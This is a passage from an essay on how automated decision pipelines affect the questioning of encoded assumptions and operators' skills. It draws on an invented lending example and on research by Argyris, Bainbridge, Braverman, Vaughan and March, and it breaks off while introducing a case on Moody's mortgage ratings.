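# How automating decisions affects the questioning of assumptions and the skills of operators

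## The two claims and the ideas behind them

A decision pipeline is a chain of steps, mostly software, that turns data into a decision or a recommendation. Banks use such pipelines to approve loans, tax offices to pick returns for audit, and insurers to settle claims. Some pipelines use a few written rules and others use statistical models, but the steps are similar. Software cleans the incoming data, a rule or model turns it into a score, a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, and the result appears on a screen or in a letter. In many organisations, a person then reviews some of the cases.

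At each step somebody had to settle on a belief about the world. Take an invented bank that lends small sums to households:

| Step | What happens | Belief behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Data intake | The form asks for the last three monthly payslips, and the software multiplies their total by four | Income is steady through the year |
| Cleaning | The software records an empty "other income" box as zero | People who leave the box blank have no other income |
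| Model | A formula based on the bank's loans from 2015 to 2019 estimates the chance of default | Today's borrowers behave like those borrowers |
| Threshold | The bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 6 per cent | Bad debts and lost interest still balance where a committee once thought they did |
| Output | The loan officer sees a score and the word "decline" | The officer needs nothing else to judge the case |
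| Human review | The officer looks only at refusals within one point of the threshold | Mistakes cluster near the threshold |

A roofer applies for a loan in February. She earns about £38,000 a year, nearly all of it between April and October, and her payslips for November to January add up to £3,000. The software puts her annual income at £12,000 and her chance of default at 6.8 per cent, which is close enough to the 6 per cent threshold for a loan officer to review the case. The officer confirms that the payslips are genuine, the arithmetic is right and the risk is above the threshold. The refusal stands, and the bank turns away someone who could easily have repaid the loan.

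An encoded assumption is a belief about the world built into a pipeline's rules, data, thresholds or model. "Income is steady through the year" is an example, and it was probably sensible when the bank lent mainly to salaried people.

Two claims recur about organisations that work this way for years. The first is that people stop asking whether the assumptions still hold. Asking that question is called re-examination. Normalisation is the process by which a choice comes to look ordinary, and so to need no reason. If the claim is right, nobody at the bank defends the three-payslip rule, because nobody thinks of it as a choice any more. The second claim is that operators, the people who run or supervise an automated system or must take over from it, gradually lose the ability to do the work themselves and to catch the system's errors.

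Either claim could be true without the other. A lending team might keep all its skills and still never question the payslip rule. Or its officers might have forgotten how to assess a household by hand while a separate group of statisticians tests the model every quarter.

Still, skill loss can feed the neglect of assumptions. Someone who reads bank statements all day sees seasonal workers' accounts every winter and can hardly overlook that the payslip rule doesn't fit them. If they read scores instead, they have fewer chances to notice that the assumption has failed and, after enough years, are less able to judge whether it has. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) quotes an accountant who experienced this as saying that once a task runs automatically, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things." How much the link matters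 depends on who else might notice the failed assumption. For example, roofers who are refused can complain, and an outside auditor may know the building trade.

### Checking an output and questioning an assumption

The loan officer checked the roofer's case properly, but she did not ask whether three winter payslips can represent a year's income. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, called this kind of checking single-loop learning and the questioning of the assumption behind it double-loop learning.

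Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, explains single-loop and double-loop learning with a thermostat. A thermostat set to 68°F turns on the heat when it detects that a room is too cold. This is single-loop learning, because it corrects an error without questioning the setting. In double-loop learning, the thermostat would also question whether it should be set to 68°F. *Chris Argyris*, a profile of his work, quotes his and Schön's 1978 definition, in which double-loop learning corrects errors through "the modification of an organization's underlying norms, policies and objectives".

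At the bank, correcting a mistyped payslip is single-loop learning, and so is retraining the clerks after an audit finds too many such errors. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 per cent after a bad year is also single-loop learning if the bank aims to hold defaults at a chosen level, as a thermostat holds a temperature, and nobody asks whether that is the right aim. An organisation can therefore adjust its pipeline constantly without ever re-examining an assumption.

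Argyris went further and argued that management information systems, quality controls and the audits of those controls are designed for single-loop learning. He described a newspaper whose rivalrous top managers wanted a tighter financial information system. A year after they got it, some errors had gone, but the harder ones were "camouflaged" inside the new system. Argyris was a consultant describing his own client, and according to the profile, he and his associates did the great majority of the research on their models of learning. The distinction is useful as vocabulary whether or not his claims about organisations are correct.

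People who worry about software tend to leave out another part of his argument, which is that skilled people work from routines they cannot easily inspect and hold on to tenaciously. When an old-fashioned lender distrusted roofers, nobody could read that assumption, whereas the payslip rule is at least written down somewhere. So finding an unquestioned assumption in a pipeline is weak evidence against automation until someone compares it with those of the people who did the job before.

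### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic statement of the problem with operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper covers industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and tries to engineer them out of the system. The designer automates whatever he can specify, which leaves the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

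Taking over requires practised skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and sends it swinging back and forth. Physical skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching may now control the plant like a beginner. This loss matters more because operators take over when something has already gone wrong and they need more skill than usual.

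Bainbridge argued that knowledge, like skill, fades without use. People readily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, so they don't retain what they learn from classroom instruction alone. Operators also need a mental picture of the plant's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to form it. An operator who must suddenly take over has no such picture and must act on very little information.

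Bainbridge knew from decades of vigilance research that people are poor at watching for rare events, but she saw a deeper difficulty in asking an operator to monitor a computer's decisions. The organisation installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator cannot redo its calculations in real time, so she can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why anyone should prefer hers when she and the computer disagree. Bainbridge called this monitoring role "an impossible task". She also concluded that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

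The argument about fast manual control mostly does not carry over from a chemical plant to a bank, because a loan refusal can wait a few days. Bainbridge ended by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are free of time pressure. The problem of asking people to check decisions they cannot properly check carries over almost unchanged. In one respect it is worse in a bank, since trouble in a plant usually shows up eventually as a rising temperature or an alarm, while nothing visible distinguishes an applicant who was wrongly refused from one who was rightly refused.

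In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. They discuss human oversight, meaning any arrangement in which a person can monitor, question, override or stop an automated decision. They argue that people who review only an agent's outputs will miss many of its errors, and that long use of such systems weakens the abilities that good review requires. Their position paper, like Bainbridge's paper, sets out what to expect and why.

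### Deskilling, upskilling and skill erosion

Recent writing on AI often uses "deskilling" for the kind of loss that Bainbridge described. The word has a different meaning in labour sociology, which affects how the evidence should be interpreted.

The sociological sense goes back to Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith who became director of Monthly Review Press. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) argued that employers redesign work so that less skilled, lower-paid people can do it. His main example was Frederick Taylor, the engineer who set out to reorganise factory work in the early twentieth century through "scientific management". Braverman found three principles in Taylor's writings. First, managers gather the knowledge that workers hold and reduce it to rules. Second, managers do all the planning, and workers follow instructions "without comprehension of the underlying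 technical reasoning or data". Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. Third, managers use their monopoly of knowledge to specify every task in advance, including the method and the time allowed.

None of this requires machines. Adam Smith's pin-makers each did one small operation all day before modern technology existed, and Braverman pointed out that a modern pin machine recombines those operations.

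Braverman wrote about the control and price of labour, but the separation of conception from execution also bears on encoded assumptions. If a head-office team chose the three-payslip rule and a branch officer applies it, she may never have known the reason for it, so the rule can go unquestioned without anyone having forgotten why it was chosen. Braverman also described something very like normalisation. In Taylor's day people argued hard over whether managers or workers should study how work is done, but less than a century later the answer seemed too natural to debate.

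The standard reply to Braverman is that work has, on the whole, become more skilled. Adler (2004) gives the American figures in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*. Farmers and farm labourers fell from 38 per cent of the workforce in 1900 to 4 per cent in 2000. Professional and technical workers rose from 4 to 16 per cent, and the share of 17-year-olds who had finished high school rose from 6 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

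Braverman had anticipated much of this. He noted that the census category of "semi-skilled" work dated from the 1930s, when an official placed anyone who operated a machine above the labourers, so a truck driver ranked above a man who could harness and manage a team of horses. He also distrusted averages, because if engineers gain knowledge while machine tenders lose it, the average can rise even though most workers understand less of what they do. Adler grants these objections some force but doubts that they can explain away so large a shift, because employers went on paying more for educated workers and almost all studies with independent measures of skill point to a modest rise.

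Other critics, such as Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, also faulted the thesis on theoretical and methodological grounds. Some of the criticism addressed a cruder theory than the one in the book. According to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), Braverman himself thought it too simple to say that capitalism steadily pushes workers into more menial jobs. Many scholars in his tradition now hold that the outcome depends on the contest between managers and workers. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, expect AI to bring deskilling and upskilling at the same time. They illustrate upskilling with Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 account of a paper mill, where automation gave production workers control of more of the process and some of their managers' functions.

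The dispute has little bearing on skill erosion, whoever is right. Deskilling is a change in jobs, whereas skill erosion happens when people lose the knowledge or ability to do a task after automation has taken it over. An employer can deskill a job by hiring cheaper staff without anyone forgetting anything. An accountant's job can also grow in pay, status and variety while the accountant forgets how to do a calculation that the software now does. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues avoid the word "deskilling" for this reason.

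They say that two kinds of knowledge can erode, knowledge of facts and rules and knowledge of how to carry out the task. They also point out that plenty of erosion is harmless. For example, few people need to change gears by hand once cars do it for them. Erosion becomes a problem when someone is still responsible for a task she no longer understands.

### Skills never learned, and errors that skilled people make

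A loan officer who joined the bank last year and has only ever seen scores never learned to read a household's accounts, so she has no such skill to lose. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues treat this kind of blocked learning as a form of erosion, but losing a skill and never acquiring it need different tests and probably different remedies, since a refresher course is of little use to someone who never learned the skill. Bainbridge had already reported a related concern. The first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, and the plants relied on skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

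Two further terms describe errors that even fully skilled people make. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less well because it is usually right. In their review of research on both, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey note that researchers had typically considered them separately. The review links complacency to situations in which manual tasks compete with monitoring for the operator's attention.

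Suppose the roofer's file contains a letter from her employer explaining the seasonal pay. An officer who reads the letter but still accepts the refusal because of the score shows automation bias. An officer who never opens the file, because the last four hundred cases were fine and other work is pressing, shows complacency. Either could be an excellent underwriter and make the mistake in their first week with the software. A missed error is therefore poor evidence of skill erosion unless there are also signs that the person could once do the task unaided and no longer can.

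### What different kinds of evidence can show

Skill is much easier to measure than the re-examination of assumptions. A researcher can switch the tool off and record how well operators do the task without it. A lack of re-examination is hard to measure because it consists of things that did not happen, such as a meeting nobody called or a rule nobody questioned. It tends to become visible only after a failure, when the documents become available.

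That is why so much of the evidence on assumptions consists of reconstructed cases and official inquiries. These can establish in detail who knew what, and when someone had a chance to question a rule but didn't. Inquiries can sometimes also compel testimony. But both begin only after a failure. If the bank's staff had noticed the seasonal workers in time and changed the form, there would have been no inquiry, so even many such cases are weak evidence of how often assumptions go unquestioned. Theory can supply a mechanism and a prediction, but it can't supply that frequency either.

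In fieldwork, researchers observe people accepting or doubting a system's output, often over months, but usually at one or two workplaces that happened to grant access. Laboratory experiments are shorter but allow more control. The experimenter can plant a known error, randomly assign people to work with or without automation, and say with some confidence what caused the difference. An afternoon in a laboratory is long enough to produce bias and complacency, but much too short to erode a skill that took ten years to build. Experiments that give people a tool and then take it away come closer to testing whether people lose skills or fail to acquire them, but these also mostly cover short periods.

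Studies of working professionals involve real stakes and cover longer periods, but caseloads, staffing and the tools themselves may change during the study. Surveys reach far more people, but they record what workers believe about their own abilities, and workers who can no longer spot errors may not realize it. Testing remedies can provide indirect evidence about causes. If regular practice without the tool restores performance, lack of practice was probably at least part of the problem. Lack of practice may still be a cause if performance doesn't recover, because the practice may have been too little or too late.

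## Theories of why automation would stop people questioning assumptions

A theory of why automation would unintentionally stop people questioning assumptions has to identify something that used to prompt the questioning and explain how automation removes it. Several of the best-known theories come from research on organisations in which software played little part, so each needs checking before it is applied to automated organisations.

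### Routines that lose their performers

Martha Feldman, an organisation theorist, spent four years observing the department that ran student housing at a large American university. Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, reported that the people who carried out the department's routines kept changing them, whereas researchers had usually treated organisational routines as fixed. For example, staff used to check rooms for damage after the students had left, and then bill them. They came to think that students ought to see the damage and answer for it, so they began inspecting rooms with the student present. In Feldman's account, people adjust a routine when it fails to produce what they wanted or when it opens up a new possibility. Sometimes they also adjust one that works as intended because they think they could do better.

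Feldman's finding suggests an argument about automation, although she was not writing about it. People who perform a routine see its results and have some freedom to do it differently next time, whereas software repeats the steps as written. An organisation that replaces these people with software therefore loses a source of change, unless somebody else notices the results and adjusts the routine.

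Each of these steps holds in some workplaces and fails in others. Housing staff could see how their decisions turned out because they dealt with the same students all year, but a loan officer never learns whether the roofer she refused would have repaid, with or without software. A clerk with a strict rulebook was never free to vary the routine, so automating her job doesn't take that freedom away. Engineers still maintain an automated pipeline and staff still answer complaints about it, but they see different results from the people who used to make the decisions. An engineer finds out at once when a payroll company changes its file format, but nothing alerts him when a file loads correctly and gives a misleading picture of a roofer's income.

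People who perform a routine also sometimes adjust what they do without changing the assumption behind it. An officer who quietly phones the employers of seasonal workers will make better decisions, but the payslip rule stays in place, perhaps for longer because her workaround hides its failures. So the argument from routines applies to a fairly narrow set of cases, in which the people replaced by automation saw the consequences of the rule and had the authority to change it, and nobody who remains can do both.

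### Categories and deviations that stop needing a reason

In *Sorting Things Out*, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star (1999) examine how a classification that somebody chose becomes infrastructure, meaning something people rely on without noticing until it breaks. One of their main cases is the International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to record causes of death. They trace the limit of about 200 categories in an early version partly to the size of the census sheets then in use. A doctor who later filled in a death certificate had no reason to consider that paper size had helped limit the list of diseases.

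Roughly, they argue that changing a set of categories becomes expensive once forms, budgets and other organisations' records depend on it. Newcomers learn the categories along with the job, so they take them as facts. After that, they say, people mostly notice the categories when something goes wrong. Automation would strengthen each of these effects, because software lets one data field feed many systems. At the bank, the three-payslip figure might feed the credit score, the interest rate and the returns the bank files with its regulator, so changing the field would mean changing all of them.

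People can be aware of an assumption that is expensive to change, though. A team can know that a category is bad and keep it because replacing it would take two years. That is inertia, which can be remedied with money. Normalisation, in the sense used here, requires that people no longer see that there is a choice. Heavy dependence on a system doesn't have to end discussion of it either. International conferences revised the disease classification roughly every ten years for much of the twentieth century. Scheduled revisions can prompt people to question assumptions, as breakdowns do elsewhere. Many pipelines have no such schedule, and they can also be wrong without breaking down.

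The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people can keep examining a problem but stop seeing it as one. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she reconstructed the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of them, which the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage, concluded that there was a margin of safety, and recommended flying again. The next flights returned safely, but more erosion appeared on some later ones. Each time, the engineers reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and each acceptance became part of the baseline for the next review. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules and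 met often to discuss the O-rings.

The shuttle case did not depend on automation, since people inspected the joints, wrote the memos and sat through the reviews. It shows that a run of harmless outcomes can turn an exception into a norm, but not that software makes this more likely. Software could have an effect in either direction. A pipeline that handles thousands of cases a day builds up a reassuring record much faster than a shuttle programme with a few flights a year, but a programmed limit stays the same after a run of good luck unless somebody deliberately changes it. NASA's engineers also had eroded rings to examine, whereas wrongly refused applicants leave the bank's staff with no evidence of error to explain away.

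### Learning from fewer kinds of experience

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) make a more direct argument about automation in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They start from the premise that organisations learn well because people try different ways of acting and judge them by what matters in the situation. Machine learning relies instead on formal statistical analysis of data, so replacing people with it risks leaving the organisation with less varied routines and less knowledge of why, and in which circumstances, its routines work. They argue that this worsens what organisation theorists call the myopia of learning, the tendency to learn from the recent and the familiar at the expense of everything else.

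Suppose the bank once had twelve branches, each with its own lending officer. One officer, who grew up in a family of builders, assessed seasonal workers on a whole year's earnings. Her loans did well, and two colleagues copied her. If one model now decides for all twelve branches, such accidental experiments no longer happen, and their results no longer enter the bank's data. The model refuses most roofers, so the next model is trained on data that include hardly any of them. Balasubramanian's *In the News and Trending* gives a similar example from hiring, in which a model picks five candidates out of a hundred within seconds and may pass over an excellent one who doesn't fit its statistical pattern.

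Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) come close to testing the narrowing premise. They used data on recruiting for professional services jobs at a Fortune 500 company to compare several ways of choosing whom to interview. Conventional algorithms, which learn from past outcomes and pick the applicants most likely to succeed, raised the share of interviewees whom the company hired, but they selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. An algorithm that also explored, by favouring some applicants because the company knew little about people like them, raised both the share hired and the diversity of the interviewees compared with the company's existing practice.

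The narrowing is real for a common type of algorithm, but it comes from what the designers told the algorithm to maximise. The company's human recruiters did not explore especially well either, which is a problem for a theory that takes human variety for granted. However, the study measured an applicant's quality by whether the company hired them after the interview. An algorithm can be very good at what Argyris called single-loop learning, searching widely for people the company will like, without prompting anyone to ask whether the company likes the right people.

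Balasubramanian acknowledges that he and his co-authors did not consider generative AI. Such a system could read the letter from the roofer's employer, explain what it means for her income and flag the payslip rule as a poor fit. He also wrote in 2024 that people were still better than machines, in many contexts, at recognising and correcting mistakes. Comparisons like that go out of date quickly, but the core of the argument doesn't depend on them. If every branch consults the same model, all the branches share its blind spots, however few.

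### Software that interprets, and goals that fit a calculation

In 1984, Richard Daft and Karl Weick described organisations as interpretation systems, whose members scan the environment, work out what the information means, and learn by acting on it. *Organizations as Digital Enactment Systems* (Constantiou, Joshi and Stelmaszak, 2023) adapts their theory to describe a possible future in which digital technologies progressively take over the scanning, then the interpreting and the learning, until they create information and act on it almost autonomously. The organisation would then no longer be a human interpretation system. In the University of Ottawa's summary of the work, Joshi says that members may then be unable to notice shifts in the environment or act on them.

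The authors illustrate the theory with high-frequency trading, in which programs read market prices and place orders in tiny fractions of a second, so no trader can interpret each price before the firm acts on it. The orders also change the prices that other programs read, so the software partly creates the environment it responds to, which is what "enactment" means here.

High-frequency trading illustrates autonomy well, but it may not be a good example of neglected assumptions. A trading firm sees its profits and losses within the day, so it soon loses money if it acts on a belief that has stopped being true. People also remained involved on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that many firms' automated systems had paused when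 prices moved beyond preset limits, which gave traders time to assess the market before resuming. Instead of interpreting each trade, people had decided what the limits should be. The speed of trading alone doesn't determine whether anyone re-examines those limits.

The idea of enactment applies better to slow pipelines with poor feedback. Because the bank refuses seasonal workers, nearly all its borrowers have steady incomes, and an analyst who checks the assumption against the bank's own loan book finds that it holds. Hendriks, in *The Impact of Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration on Learning in Teams*, raises a related concern about hiring, where AI that acts on its own beliefs can reshape what an organisation regards as a good candidate. This mechanism can operate even when everyone is diligent and skilled, but only if the organisation looks solely at its own data. An analyst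 who bought repayment records from a credit bureau could test the assumption against outside evidence.

In *Insights from "the machine stops" to better understand rational assumptions* (2020), Dirk Lindebaum, Mikko Vesa and Frank den Hond focus on the goals that people pursue through software. They use Max Weber's distinction between judging a decision by whether it follows from rules and calculation (formal rationality) and judging it by the values it serves (substantive rationality). They call algorithms "supercarriers" of formal rationality. The paper's title refers to E. M. Forster's 1909 short story, in which people live underground and depend on a vast Machine for everything. These people come to revere the Machine, forget how it works, and are helpless when it fails.

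The argument is that an algorithm needs a goal it can calculate, so considerations that are hard to calculate drop out. People who work with the results then gradually come to treat a correct calculation as a good decision, and they stop arguing about ends. The bank's 6 per cent threshold fits the first two steps, because it balances bad debts against lost interest and leaves out whatever the committee thought about the bank's duty to local tradespeople. But a calculable goal can also start an argument about values, because somebody has to propose a number and other people can object to it. The claim that people's beliefs gradually change is empirical, and a short story can illustrate it but can't support it. Weber's main example of formal rationality was a bureaucracy staffed by clerks, so the effect would not be unique to algorithms. Studies would need to measure how much worse algorithms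 make it, if they do.

### Losing the expertise that a good question requires

The arguments so far could apply even to highly skilled people, but the theory of technology dominance connects the neglect of assumptions to skill. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed it in 1998 to explain why large professional firms had given up on the expert systems they had championed a decade earlier. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) keeps the theory's eight propositions and adds an account of the psychology behind them.

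In this theory, reliance means using a system's processes and outputs in one's own decision. Among people with low to moderate experience, those with less experience rely more. Experienced people rely on a system when the task is complex, they know the system, and it seems to reason as an expert would. A novice who relies on an expert-level system cannot tell whether its advice is reasonable and risks making a bad decision, while an expert who relies on it should make better decisions.

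The theory predicts that, in the long run, continued use erodes individual expertise and widespread use slows the growth of knowledge in the whole profession. According to the 2022 extension, novices put their effort into completing the system's screens, so they learn the surface features of cases and miss the underlying structure. Experts who can choose when to take part gradually stop doing so. Sutton and colleagues call these absences "skill layoffs" and argue that long ones push an expert back towards the level of a novice. Because less experienced people rely more on the system, the loss of expertise can lead to more reliance and further loss.

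In a 2011 experiment by Seow, people used software to assess a company's internal controls, its safeguards against error and fraud. One version made users mark each control on a set list as present or absent. Another offered a similar list but let users write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Users of the stricter version were much more likely to miss weaknesses that were not on the list. They had in effect accepted the assumption that the list was complete. A printed checklist might well have had the same result, so the experiment is better evidence about rigid formats than about software.

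There is less evidence on long-term effects. Dowling and colleagues (2008) asked auditors from several firms to identify audit risks by hand. Those whose firms had used highly restrictive software during their careers did significantly worse than those from firms with looser software. This fits the theory, but the auditors were not randomly assigned to firms, and firms that buy restrictive software may also recruit or train differently. There is also evidence on the other side. When Arnold and colleagues (2004) gave insolvency specialists a system that worked with them and offered advice, it made experts' judgements less biased but novices' judgements worse.

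The proposition about whole professions is the closest to the first claim of this inquiry and the hardest to test. Sutton and colleagues predict that discussion of how to improve a profession will stagnate after prolonged use of intelligent systems, but they also ask how anyone would know that a field's knowledge had stagnated. They allow that such systems may instead trigger new knowledge through advances in design. Because they don't say when to expect each outcome, almost any history of a profession would fit.

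### Rules that people can read and challenge

The main reason to think that automation might increase re-examination is that somebody has to state a rule in order to program it. The old-fashioned lender never had to state his distrust of roofers. Once a rule is stated, people are more likely to ask questions about it, such as which three payslips to count. Przegalinska makes this argument in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique* against Dariusz Jemielniak, who argues that AI erodes the rationality of organisations. She cites Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who see formal systems as open to challenge because people can examine their logic. These three proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. Suppose the bank wrote to tell the roofer that she would have received the loan with an annual income of £15,000. She earns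 £38,000, so she would see immediately that the bank had her income wrong.

A case that critics of algorithms often cite also supports this reply. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined an algorithm that helped decide which patients should get extra medical care. It used the cost of a patient's treatment as a stand-in for the patient's need for care. Black patients had used less care for reasons other than being healthier, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Przegalinska treats the finding as an argument for choosing better proxies and auditing for bias. One could add that researchers found the assumption because it was a defined target in a working system with records. It would have been far harder to show that thousands of doctors were each making the same substitution in their heads.

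However, people may not read a rule even when they can. The hospitals were already using the algorithm when outside researchers identified the problem. Companies often keep their models secret, and people can't read a large statistical model's assumptions from its weights. Even where explanations are available, users may ignore them. Sutton and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which Jensen and colleagues found no evidence that experts looked at a decision aid's information about the strategies it used. Writing a rule down probably leads people to question it mostly while they are writing it, when they still disagree about what it should be, whereas the theories of normalisation are about the years that follow.

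Przegalinska's other main objection is that critics compare AI with a human judge who hardly exists. She agrees that badly designed systems suppress the ability to question one's own premises, which Jemielniak values. But Argyris and Schön found single-loop learning throughout organisations that had no AI, and she cites Vaughan's study as one of the most detailed accounts of people in an organisation failing to notice that something was going wrong. Standard procedures, office politics and performance targets limit what employees question. She concludes that critics should compare organisations that combine people and algorithms with organisations that use people alone, and she calls the evidence on that comparison mixed.

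The objection is a good one, but it doesn't establish that pipelines do no harm. Human routines may harden and automated ones may harden further, and a lender with an odd prejudice affects one branch while a pipeline applies its assumption everywhere. (A correction also takes effect everywhere, which is a real advantage once somebody makes it.)

### Simulating organisations in which people and machines learn

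*Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, *MIS Quarterly*, 2021) simulates an organisation to study what it learns when it combines human and machine learning. It extends a model by the organisation theorist James March.

In March's 1991 model, reality is a list of facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Every member of the organisation holds a belief about each fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. The organisation also has a "code", a shared set of beliefs that stands for its rules and procedures. In each round, members adopt the code's beliefs with some fixed probability. The code in turn learns from those members whose beliefs match reality better than its own do. If more of them disagree with the code about a fact than agree with it, by a margin of *k* people, the code switches with probability

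1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

where *p* is the rate at which the code learns. With *p* at 0.1, a margin of one person gives a 10 per cent chance of a switch in that round, and a margin of ten gives about 65 per cent.

March's best-known result is that organisations can end up knowing more when their members learn slowly. Quick learners adopt the organisation's shared beliefs, called the code, before their own knowledge has been added to it, and once everyone agrees, nobody can correct it. Slow adoption preserves disagreement, and modellers call it exploration, as opposed to the exploitation of quick adoption. March also modelled turbulence, in which the facts change, and turnover, in which new members replace old ones. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) recounts his finding that there may be a best rate of turnover, because newcomers bring in beliefs that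 the veterans have given up.

Sturm and colleagues added machine-learning systems to this organisation. Zhang (2023), in *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning*, explains that these systems take in beliefs from people, learn independently, and keep adding what they learn to the organisation's shared knowledge. The experimenters can vary how capable the systems are at the start and how intensively people adjust them afterwards, which the paper calls reconfiguration. *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) reports the findings and the conditions under which they hold.

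People had less need to explore, but only when the systems were highly capable from the start. In that case, members could adopt the code quickly without the usual loss, because the machines supplied new beliefs. This is nearly the opposite of what Balasubramanian and colleagues predict.

Human adjustment of the systems mostly helped, but how much depended on both the system and the people. Adjusting weak systems always helped, though each further adjustment brought smaller gains if people adopted the code quickly and larger gains if they were exploring. When systems were strong and people were exploring, some adjustment helped but a lot did harm, probably because explorers hold many untested beliefs and heavy adjustment feeds these into a system that was already performing well. Sturm concludes that organisations need at least moderate adjustment, should never take people out of the loop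 completely, and should involve subject experts as well as the IT department.

In turbulent settings, relying on machine learning helped the organisation keep up with a changing reality, and capable systems became more valuable as turbulence increased. This held only if people kept exploring, the organisation quickly turned the beliefs of its knowledgeable members into shared knowledge, and it invested heavily in setting up the systems. When these conditions were met, the organisation had less need for drastic measures such as forcing staff turnover.

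The condition about exploration matters most here because, according to the critics' theories, automation weakens exploration. In the simulation, the experimenter sets how people learn, so they don't explore less after ten years of relying on the machines, as the theory of technology dominance predicts they would. The result therefore shows that machine learning and human questioning can work well together if the questioning continues, but leaves open whether it would. March's framework also fixes the list of facts in advance. Turbulence changes the answers but never adds a question, so the simulation doesn't cover the bank's problem, which is that nobody has "Does this applicant work seasonally?" on the list.

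Follow-up simulations point in the same direction. Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues found in 2023 that organisations did best when people and AI assistants influenced each other's learning equally. In *Organizational Learning and Enactment*, the group reported that the best division of work depends largely on how the people learn. Sturm's dissertation also describes one real case, a single group of traders who worked alongside a machine-learning system. Together they did better than either did alone. The system tended to stick with what worked, and its advice prompted the traders to look elsewhere and drop some settled habits. Sturm warns that the benefit may not last, because it came from differences between the traders and the system that are likely to shrink as each adopts the other's insights.

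### Observations that would separate the two sides

Both sides accept that organisations neglect to question their assumptions. They disagree about whether automation makes this worse, so they make different predictions about what a researcher would observe.

| What to observe | If automation suppresses questioning | If it leaves questioning alone or helps it |
|---|---|---|
| Time between a change in the world and a change in the rule | Longer in automated units than in comparable manual ones | The same or shorter |
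| Kinds of change in the pipeline's revision history | Mostly bug fixes and moved thresholds | Also new categories, new data and revised goals |
| People who first spot a failed assumption | Mostly outsiders, such as applicants, auditors and researchers | Often the staff who run the pipeline |
| Staff's ability to give the reason for a rule | Declines as the pipeline ages, even where documents exist | Holds up where the rule and its reason are in writing |
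| Variety of cases the organisation accepts | Shrinks with each retraining | Stays wide where designers build in exploration |

The time it takes to change a rule is the most informative of these, provided there is a manual unit to compare with. For example, two lenders in the same town might use the same payslip rule, one in software and the other in a staff handbook. As seasonal work spreads, the rule gets worse at both. If the lender with the handbook changes it after two years and the lender with the software takes six, that supports the theories, at least if the two are otherwise alike. If both take equally long, the problem is with rules in general, automated or not. Who first spots a failure is weaker evidence, because assumptions that staff catch early seldom leave a public record.

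## Two reconstructed cases: Moody's mortgage ratings and NASA's ozone data

Organisations rarely publish a record of which assumptions their staff questioned. Such a record exists for Moody's, the credit rating agency, because two official inquiries questioned its staff and published its emails after the 2008 financial crisis. *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia* (Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser, 2023) uses that record to explain how Moody's kept improving its rating models but failed to adapt to a transformed mortgage market. A smaller record survives of how NASA handled satellite measurements of ozone in the early 1980s, and it contradicts the popular story that software hid the ozone hole from NASA's scientists.

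### How Moody's rated mortgage securities

Moody's grades debts on a scale from AAA, the safest, down to C. Before the crisis it graded thousands of mortgage-backed securities. To make one, a bank buys many home loans, pools them, and sells investors the right to the borrowers' repayments in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses. In a $100 million pool with $20 million of lower tranches, investors in the top tranche lose nothing until the pool has lost more than $20 million. Moody's had to decide how large the lower tranches needed to be for the top tranche to deserve AAA.

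Omidvar and colleagues break the work into six steps:

1. The bank sent Moody's a "loan tape", usually a spreadsheet with details of every loan in the pool.
2. A Moody's analyst ran the tape through a model, which estimated the pool's losses and the cushion needed for AAA.
3. The analyst discussed the deal with the bank and recommended a rating.
4. A committee of other analysts and managers debated the recommendation and voted.
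5. The analyst ran an updated tape, now divided into tranches, to confirm that the loans had not materially changed.
6. Moody's published the ratings, monitored the security, and upgraded or downgraded it if necessary.

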